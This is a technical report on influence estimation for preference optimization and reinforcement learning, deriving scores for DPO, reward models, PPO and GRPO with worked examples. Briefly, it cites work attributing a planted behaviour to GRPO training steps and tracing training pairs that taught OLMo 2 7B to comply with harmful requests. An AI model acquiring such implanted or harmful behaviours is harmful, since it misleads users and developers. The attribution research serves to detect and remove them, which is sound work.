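# Influence estimation for preference optimization and reinforcement learning

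## What does an influence score measure, and what do preference training and reinforcement learning change?

Influence estimation, or training data attribution, is a family of methods for estimating how much one training example changed what a machine-learning model does. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by lowering a loss, which measures the model's error on a collection of examples. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a single example can shift nearly all of them a little, so nobody can tell which example influenced which answer just by inspecting the finished model. An influence score estimates the effect of one training example on a target function, the quantity whose change one wants to explain. The target might be the log-probability of a particular answer, the negative of the loss on some held-out data, or the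 model's expected reward.

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studied how single observations can distort a fit. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. In one experiment, they trained a simple classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They had first removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, and 3 of the 4 who remained were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The reason was not apparent from its learned weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the cause, because the four training children scored 30 to 40 times as high, in absolute value, as the next most influential patients.

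*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It identified fine-tuning from human preferences, on which the usefulness and safety of assistants depend, as a remaining gap.

### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

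The quantity behind most influence scores is the leave-one-out effect. Train a model with example $z$, train it again without $z$, and compare the target function $f$ at the two sets of parameters $\theta$:

$$\text{LOO}(z;f) = f(\theta_{\text{with } z}) - f(\theta_{\text{without } z}).$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ raised the target. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sign convention for preference data. To measure the effect on a loss, we use the negative loss as the target function, so a positive value always means the example helped.

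Measuring the effect for all $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. The measurement is also noisy, because two runs on identical data with different random seeds can produce noticeably different networks, and the effect of one example among many thousands is tiny by comparison.

The influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. Let $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ be the average loss over the training set and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimize it. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter, is zero:

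$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term becomes $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}$, where $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second term leaves $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Hence

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

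Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The chain rule then turns the change in parameters into a change in the target, and the influence score is

$$I(z;f)=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\text{LOO}(z;f).$$

The last factor, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, describes how strongly the example moves the parameters and in which direction. This gradient is small for an example that the model already fits well, which therefore has little influence, and large for an outlier or a mislabelled example. The first factor, $\nabla f$, picks out the directions in parameter space that matter for the target. The inverse Hessian, between them, accounts for the rest of the training data. One example can move the parameters only a little in directions where the other examples constrain them firmly, because the loss curves steeply there, but it can move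 them a lot in directions where the other examples hardly vary.

Koh and Liang tested whether the formula needs its middle factor, $H^{-1}$, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula scored every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7. The full formula scored many of those 7s as harmful.

The inverse also takes the most computation. With $p$ parameters, forming and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. Practical methods avoid building the matrix. They approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each target, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Zhang and colleagues use a faster shortcut that replaces $H$ with the identity matrix. This leaves the gradient dot product, which is the inner product of the example's gradient with the target's gradient.

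Koh and Liang found that the approximation closely matched the actual changes after retraining for a classifier trained on 55,000 digit images. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. Later results for neural networks were worse, and in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained why. The derivation assumes that there is a unique minimum and that training reaches it, but neural networks usually have many minima and practitioners usually stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so implementations add a damping term $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which in effect penalizes movement away from the trained parameters.

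Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Three dominated: retraining from scratch differs from continuing at the trained parameters, damping holds the parameters close to their trained values, and retraining an unfinished model partly just trains it for longer. For most networks, the errors from linearization and the numerical solver were at least ten times smaller. The scores did match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to their current values. An influence score on a neural network is therefore a local quantity, which may suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because fine-tuning makes only a short move away from a trained model.

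### TracIn and TRAK

A second approach does without the minimum altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training run as it happened. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, takes one example at step $t$ and moves the parameters against its gradient: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. For a small step the target changes by about $-\eta_t\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$. Adding this up over all the steps that used $z$ gives

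$$\text{TracIn}(z;f)=-\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If $f$ is the negative loss on a test example, the two minus signs cancel, and the score is a weighted sum of dot products between two loss gradients. The score is positive when steps that improve the model on $z$ also improve it on the test example.

In practice, training averages the gradient over a minibatch of $b$ examples, so TracIn weights each example's contribution by $1/b$. Since replaying every step is impractical, the usual version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the true change in loss at each step. They also mislabelled 10% of the images in a standard photo dataset and ranked all images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the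 TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top fifth of the influence function ranking contained less than half.

These numbers are respectable, but they come from small image classifiers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the idealized definition assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent without momentum, which is unrealistic in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy. Developers almost always train language models with more complex optimizers such as Adam, whose step is not a simple multiple of the gradient.

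TracIn also differs from the leave-one-out effect because it divides the change during one training run among the training examples. In the idealized version, these shares add up exactly to the total change. If the training set contains the same example twice, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero. TracIn still assigns each copy a share of the change.

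*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method to estimate the effect of retraining without a given example. It treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It then averages the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. It was nearly as accurate as methods that need thousands of trained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

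### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model predicts a response's rating from two features, whether the response cites a source ($x_1$) and whether it is long ($x_2$). The prediction is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and the loss is half the squared error. There are three training examples. Response A cites a source and is short, B is long and cites nothing, and C is long and cites a source. The raters gave 0 to A and B, and 3 to C.

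The best fit is $\theta=(1,1)$, which predicts 1, 1 and 2. Take $\theta_1$, the credit for citing a source, as the target function, so that $\nabla f=(1,0)$. The Hessian and its inverse are

$$H=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For B the loss gradient is $(0,1)$, and the influence score is $-\frac13\,(1,0)\,H^{-1}(0,1)^\top=+\frac13$. The table lists the influence scores for all three, the gradient dot products (with signs flipped so that positive means raised), and the true leave-one-out effects.

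| Response | Loss gradient at the best fit | Gradient dot product | Influence function | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: source, short, rated 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.67 | −2 |
| B: no source, long, rated 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | +0.33 | +1 |
| C: source, long, rated 3 | (−1, −1) | +1 | +0.33 | +1 |

B contains no source, so its gradient has no component along $\theta_1$ and the gradient dot product is zero. Yet without B the best fit is $(0,3)$, which gives no credit for citing a source. Including B lowers the credit for length, so the credit for the source must rise to fit C's high rating. The inverse Hessian accounts for this indirect effect but underestimates its size by a factor of three, because one example in three is a large share of the data. With ten copies of each response, the estimate for one copy of B is 0.0333 and the true effect is 0.0357.

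TracIn also gives B a score of exactly zero at every step. If we start from $\theta=(0,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and train on C, then B, then C again, the credit for the source goes from 0 to 0.3, stays at 0.3, and rises to 0.543. Without the step on B, it would have ended at 0.540. The extra 0.003 is due to B, but it appears during the second step on C, so TracIn attributes it to C. Effects that act through later training steps are easy to ignore in an example this small, but they cause a good part of the difficulty in reinforcement learning.

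### How preference training and reinforcement learning work

Preference training starts from comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks one as better. The result is a preference pair, with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ to a response. They rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers one response equal to $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss is

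$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A second stage trains the language model, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, to produce responses with a high score. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from before this stage.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss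 on the policy itself, the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big),\qquad \hat r_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}\quad\text{for }k=w,l.$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and their difference is DPO's margin. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2\approx0.69$.

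Reinforcement learning proper proceeds in rounds. The current model generates responses, or rollouts, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the model trains on them before generating the next batch. The most common algorithm of this type has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). For a rollout $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{|y|}$ (a token is a word or piece of a word), it maximizes the average over rollouts of

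$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollout, and $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change that probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing any gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

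PPO needs a second network of about the same size to estimate what was expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and every token of rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The objective is PPO's clipped expression averaged over the group, minus a penalty for distance from the reference model:

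$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\Big],$$

with $D_{i,t}$ an estimate of that distance at each token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, sums the method up as a comparison of several answers to one question. Take a group of four in which one answer is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0). The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two of the four are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 1.

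Implementations vary, and an influence calculation has to follow the objective that the developers actually trained on. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a single update per batch of rollouts. With a single update, $\rho$ is exactly 1 and the clipping has no effect. More recent systems, such as *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), often leave out the distance penalty.

### Which assumptions fail

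The derivations of the influence function and TracIn assume a fixed list of examples, each with its own loss, and a target that resembles that loss. Reward-model training and DPO keep the fixed list. One can insert either loss into the formulas, but the resulting score is difficult to interpret. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the formulas to reward models in this way.

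In ordinary supervised training, each example includes a correct output, and training on the example raises the probability of that output. A preference label only ranks two responses, and the chosen one may itself be poor. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so the pair constrains the difference between the rewards but not their level. In DPO, the log-probability of the chosen response can fall by 1 while that of the rejected one falls by 3, and the margin still grows by $2\beta$. The gradient of the DPO loss is a weighted difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A pair can therefore affect the model in at least two ways, by changing the log-probability of the chosen response and by changing that of the rejected one, and a single score on the margin combines these effects.

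Held-out preference data have the same defect. Zhang and colleagues argue that because annotators are subjective, the gradient of the validation loss is an imperfect proxy for what people want. A high score may then mean only that a pair agrees with the comparisons in the validation set. Min and colleagues use this dependence by building validation sets for specific purposes, such as one in which the better answers are all concise. A pair's influence is therefore defined only relative to a chosen target.

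The loss also differs from the behavior researchers want to explain, such as why a chatbot flatters users or writes at such length. A reward model only scores text, so a preference pair affects the chatbot's behavior through the reward model and then through reinforcement learning. An influence score on the reward model's validation loss covers only the first of these steps. DPO shortens the path, but its loss is still computed on two given texts, whereas in use the model writes its own. In PPO and GRPO, the natural target is the expected reward, which is an average over whatever the current model generates. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this target has no fixed validation set, because the data used to evaluate the model change along with it.

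The most serious failure is that in reinforcement learning the training data depend on the model. Removing one rollout from the third round slightly changes the model's parameters, so in the fourth round it generates and trains on different rollouts. "The same training run without this example" could then mean a run that keeps the original later rollouts or one in which the altered model generates new ones, and these define different leave-one-out effects. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates an optimization effect, through the parameter updates, from a sampling effect, through the later rollouts. The sampling effect is hard to compute because drawing a sample is a random, discrete event with no gradient of its own.

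Within a single round of GRPO, the loss is not a sum over separate examples, because each rollout's advantage depends on all the rewards in its group. Removing one rollout therefore changes the advantage of every other rollout for that prompt. In the group of four above, deleting one of the three wrong answers lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.73 to 1.41. The advantage also scales the gradient, so large gradients can be mistaken for meaningful ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that ranking GRPO training steps by gradient size alone, with no target function, was 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance at identifying the steps behind a planted behavior.

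### Signs in the literature

The main papers use different sign conventions, so a reader who moves between them can easily mistake a harmful example for a helpful one. From here on, this report uses the convention of the leave-one-out effect above, where a positive score means that training on the example raised the target function. For a loss, the target function is the negative of the loss, so a positive score means that training on the example lowered the loss. The table shows how to convert the published scores to this convention.

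| Work | What a positive published score means | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | The example raised the test loss | Reverse the sign |
| Min and colleagues | The pair raised the reward model's validation loss | Reverse the sign |
| Garima and colleagues | The example lowered the test loss | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | The pair lowered the validation loss | None |
| Hu and colleagues | The record raised the target, such as return | None |
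| Liu and colleagues | The sample raised the return | None |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, taking the target without the sample minus the target with it. But their target is the negative of a proxy for the return (the total reward a policy collects). The two reversals cancel, so a negative score marks a sample whose removal would improve the policy.

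## How is the influence of one preference pair in DPO computed?

The gradient dot product applies directly to DPO because DPO uses a fixed list of training examples. However, the gradient of each example has a different form than in ordinary training because it depends on both responses in the preference pair.

### The gradient of the loss

Write $m=\hat r_w-\hat r_l$ for the margin, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) differentiates this in two steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin comes first. Since $\log\sigma(m)=-\log(1+e^{-m})$,

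$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m}=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-(1-\sigma(m)).$$

The margin in turn depends on the parameters through the log-probabilities of the two responses. The reference model stays frozen during training, so its terms have no gradient, and

$$\nabla m=\beta\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad g_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\quad\text{for }k=w,l.$$

Multiplying the two gives

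$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,(g_w-g_l).$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, opposite to this gradient. A small step in that direction always widens the pair's own margin, but it can also make the chosen response less likely. The chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$, which is negative when the rejected response has a much larger gradient that points roughly the same way.

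The factor $\omega=1-\sigma(m)$ is the pair's weight. It equals the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model and the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. At the start of training, every margin $m$ is 0 and every weight is 0.5. A pair that the model ranks wrongly has a weight above 0.5 (0.88 at a margin of −2), while a pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

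A margin of 4 can come from small changes per token. With $\beta=0.1$, the setting that Zhang and colleagues use, it means that the log-probability gap between the two responses has moved by 40 relative to the reference model. If each response has 200 tokens, an average shift of 0.1 per token, in opposite directions for the two responses, is enough.

### The score between two pairs

Let the target function be the negative DPO loss on a validation pair $d'$, and mark everything that belongs to that pair with a prime. For a training pair $d$, the gradient dot product is $\nabla L(d')\cdot\nabla L(d)$. Inserting the DPO gradient on both sides gives

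$$I(d;d')=\beta^2\,\omega\,\omega'\,(g'_w-g'_l)\cdot(g_w-g_l).$$

Zhang and colleagues average this over a validation set of $N$ pairs:

$$I(d)=\beta\,\omega\,\Big\langle\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\big(g_w^{(i)}-g_l^{(i)}\big),\;g_w-g_l\Big\rangle.$$

The average on the left of the comma is the same for every training pair, so it needs computing only once. Each training pair then requires one gradient and one inner product.

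The constant $\beta^2$ does not affect the ranking within one training run, but it makes scores from runs with different values of $\beta$ incomparable. The weight $\omega$ measures how far the model is from fitting the training pair. The weight $\omega'$ measures the same for the validation pair, so validation pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence contribute little to the score. The inner product measures whether the two pairs push the parameters in the same direction, and it alone determines the sign of the score. All of these except $\beta$ depend on the current parameters, which is why Zhang and colleagues argue that the value of a preference pair depends on both the pair and the model.

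In ordinary supervised training the inner product would compare one response with one other. Here it expands into four comparisons:

$$g'_w\cdot g_w+g'_l\cdot g_l-g'_w\cdot g_l-g'_l\cdot g_w.$$

A pair can therefore score highly because its chosen response has a gradient like that of the validation pair's chosen response, or because the two pairs' rejected responses are alike, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases. The formula also treats chosen and rejected responses symmetrically, but this is not evidence that both matter equally in the end. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works and that the quality of the rejected ones may matter rather little. This result concerns whole datasets and does not contradict the formula.

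Suppose that only two directions in parameter space matter, one that makes the model cite sources and one that makes its answers longer. A training pair has $g_w=(3,4)$ and $g_l=(1,0)$, so the difference is $(2,4)$ and the pair mostly trains the model to write longer answers. In the validation pair, the chosen response cites its sources and the rejected one is wordy, with $g'_w=(4,1)$ and $g'_l=(1,2)$, a difference of $(3,-1)$. The inner product is $2\times3-4\times1=2$. With $\beta=0.1$ and both margins at zero, the score is $0.01\times0.5\times0.5\times2=0.005$. The training pair helps slightly, because the benefit from citing sources is larger than the harm from longer answers. If the training pair's margin had already reached 4, the score would be 0.00018.

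A score near zero can therefore mean either that the pair is unrelated to the target or that the model has learned the pair so well that its weight is close to zero. Scoring only the final model will miss pairs whose effect came in the first few hundred steps. TracIn instead sums over checkpoints, so each pair is counted with the weight it had at each checkpoint.

### Removing a pair and swapping its labels

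A suspicious pair can be deleted, or one can keep it and exchange the chosen and rejected labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a binary classification problem in which each pair of responses has a label of +1 or −1. A swap just flips that sign, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Compare it with the original loss:

$$-\log\sigma(-m)-\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big)=\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)}=m.$$

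The two losses differ by exactly the margin, so their gradients differ by the gradient of the margin, $\beta(g_w-g_l)$, whatever the margin's value. Deleting the pair sets its gradient to zero, which changes the total gradient by $(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla m$, an amount that shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin | Change from removal (in units of $\nabla m$) | Change from swapping | Swap relative to removal |
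|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 8.4 times |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 56 times |

Deletion and relabelling therefore need different rankings. The formula as written ranks pairs for deletion, but a ranking for relabelling should leave out the training weight $\omega$, since a pair with a margin of 4 can rank near the bottom for deletion and near the top for relabelling.

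These figures describe a change made at the current parameters. When developers edit the dataset and retrain from the beginning, every margin starts at 0, and a swap initially has twice the effect of a removal. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retraining after swapping top-ranked pairs reduced a harmful behavior by 78%, compared with 63% after removing the same number of top-ranked pairs. Swaps had the larger effect, as expected, but it could not have been twice as large because doubling 63% gives more than 100%.

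### Long responses

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient:

$$g_w=\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}).$$

A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have larger gradients. If the gradients of single tokens pointed in unrelated directions, a response of 400 tokens would have a gradient about twice as large as one of 100 tokens, and if they all pointed the same way, four times as large. A pair can then rank highly mainly because its responses are long. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that length also distorts training. When the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, its tokens inflate the implicit reward and dominate the update, and the model becomes verbose. The higher influence score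 is therefore partly correct, because long responses do change the model more, but it doesn't show that the content of the pair is relevant.

Length also has the opposite effect, because the margin is a sum over tokens too. Long pairs tend to reach large margins sooner, so their weights fall sooner. Where both responses open with the same words, the gradients of those tokens cancel exactly because the context is the same. All other tokens have their gradients scaled by the same factor $\beta$, whether they carry the answer or belong to a stock phrase.

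Some developers train with a length-normalized version of DPO, which replaces the summed log-ratio with its mean per token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, adopts it so that a difference in length is not mistaken for a difference in quality. The score then uses $g_w/|y_w|$ and $g_l/|y_l|$ in place of $g_w$ and $g_l$, along with a different $\beta$, which *Limite 1B* sets to 5. Each token's factor is $\beta/|y|$, which is 0.1 for a 50-token response, as in ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.025 for a 200-token response. It is easy to pick the wrong formula. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is true of the variant it trains with but not of the original loss.

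### Which target to choose

A validation pair is not the only possible target. Someone who has seen the model give a strange answer $y^*$ to a prompt $x^*$ may simply want to know which pairs made that answer more likely. The target is then $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)$, with gradient $g^*$, and the score becomes

$$I(d;y^*)=\beta\,\omega\;g^*\cdot(g_w-g_l).$$

The validation weight has gone, and only two comparisons remain, one with the chosen response and one with the rejected response.

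The two targets can give quite different scores. In the example above, the score is $0.1\times0.5\times(4\times2+1\times4)=0.6$ for the validation pair's chosen answer alone and $0.1\times0.5\times(1\times2+2\times4)=0.5$ for its rejected answer. The training pair raises the log-probability of both answers by nearly the same amount, and only the difference of 0.1 affects how they compare.

The gradient of a single answer mixes the effects of its topic, language, length and tone. *Concept Influence* (2026) criticizes the usual reliance on one output for a similar reason and proposes using concepts represented inside the model as targets. Using a pair of answers to the same prompt cancels much of what the two have in common, but someone has to supply the second answer, and that choice determines what the influence scores measure. The training pairs ranked most influential would differ depending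 on whether a flattering answer is compared with a blunt one of equal length or a neutral one half as long.

Goodfire built its target this way to study OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests when a formatting instruction followed, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. In each validation pair, they put the harmful response in the chosen position and a harmless one in the rejected position, so a positive score means a training pair promoted the harmful behavior. They computed the scores with LESS, an existing gradient method that they adapted to DPO. LESS averages over several checkpoints and rescales the gradients to match the Adam optimizer's steps.

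With a validation pair, one can measure influence on either its loss or its margin. Using the margin removes $\omega'$ from the formula (and one minus sign from the derivation), so validation pairs the model has already learned keep their full weight. The margin seems the better option for tracing a behavior that the model now shows reliably, because the loss on such pairs is close to zero and so is its gradient.

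What developers ultimately care about is often neither a pair nor an answer but the average quality of what the model writes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, take that as the target, with an external score $q$ for how well a response suits a particular user. They estimate the gradient of expected quality from the two responses in the pair itself. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference, the estimate is $q_wg_w+q_lg_l$, and its inner product with the DPO update is

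$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big[q_w\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)+q_l\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)\Big].$$

They then assume that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular and about equally large, with squared norm $C$. The expression simplifies to $\frac{C\beta}{2}(q_w-q_l)$, so the best pairs are those with the largest gap in quality, and finding them doesn't require computing any gradients.

This shortcut is convenient, but it assumes that the two gradients have equal size, which is a strong assumption for sums over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has quality 0.8 and a squared gradient size of 100, and the rejected one has quality 0.5 and a squared gradient size of 400 because it is four times as long. The shortcut predicts an improvement, but the bracket in the full expression equals $80-200=-120$, which predicts a decline. The estimate also uses only the pair's own prompt, so it does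 not measure how the pair affects answers to other prompts, which is usually the purpose of an influence score.

### An early attempt to cover every stage

The first adaptations to preference training were rougher. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25% on average. To find the data responsible, they used DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function that avoids inverting the Hessian, and adapted it in three ways.

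The error bound for DataInf grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Because Li and colleagues had trained all the weights, they took the difference between the trained and original weights in each linear layer and kept only its best rank-4 approximation. The scores describe this compressed model, and a rank-4 approximation may not capture the changes from full training well.

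They also used pairs instead of single examples for both training and evaluation. The training pairs were the human comparisons. Each evaluation pair consisted of the model's outputs on a test prompt before and after the training stage in question, so the target was the change caused by that stage. The order of the two outputs determines the sign of every score, and the paper is inconsistent about this order. They put the earlier output in the chosen position, but they also interpret a positive score as meaning that a training pair contributed to the change, which requires the later output to be in that position.

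The remaining adaptation was to give each stage its own loss. Supervised fine-tuning kept the language-modelling loss, averaged over tokens, and DPO used the DPO loss. PPO had no suitable loss because it trains on the model's own rollouts. Li and colleagues instead used the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, reasoning that the reward model's scores guide PPO. The influence scores for this stage therefore leave out the reinforcement learning that follows reward-model training. All four language models shared one public reward model, which ranked 69% of held-out comparisons correctly.

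Li and colleagues justify using DataInf by noting that all these losses are convex. However, the derivation needs losses that are convex in the neural network's parameters, and these are convex only in the margin or the log-probabilities. The evidence for the scores is also thin. Li and colleagues report that the average scores agree with the observed changes in behavior and that scores for hand-picked harmful examples mostly match intuition, but they did not retrain without the pairs they had identified. The averages are also hard to interpret because each is divided by the largest single score. For example, the average for the effect of supervised fine-tuning on truthfulness in the 6.9-billion-parameter model was only 0.021 because a few examples had very large scores. The paper mainly demonstrates that one can run the calculation at every stage.

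### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Even the plain dot product is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed almost 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor to score 5,000 training pairs against 3,000 validation pairs with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. That is about 4.35 seconds per pair (their table labels the figure as pairs per second, but the totals show that it is seconds per pair). At that speed, the full dataset of about 49,000 training and 12,000 validation pairs would take about 75 hours.

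Better engineering can make this faster. Goodfire scored 378,000 pairs on a model about seven times as large in 128 H100-hours, or 1.2 H100-seconds per pair, probably because it computed gradients only for the LoRA parameters. Leaving out layers is riskier, since Li and colleagues found their results largely unchanged without the first half of the layers, but Zhang and colleagues found that influence is sometimes concentrated in particular layers and sometimes spread over all of them.

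Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes that need no gradients. The first, LossDiff, trains an auxiliary model on the validation pairs, starting from the current model, and measures how much this lowers the loss on each training pair:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d)=L(d;\theta)-L(d;\theta_{\text{val}}).$$

It works because a dot product is symmetric. If training on $d$ lowers the validation loss, then training on the validation data lowers the loss on $d$, and to first order by the same amount. Suppose that a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ produces the auxiliary model, $\theta_{\text{val}}=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$. Expanding the loss on $d$ around $\theta$ gives

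$$\text{LossDiff}(d)\approx\eta\,\nabla L(d;\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)=\eta\,I(d).$$

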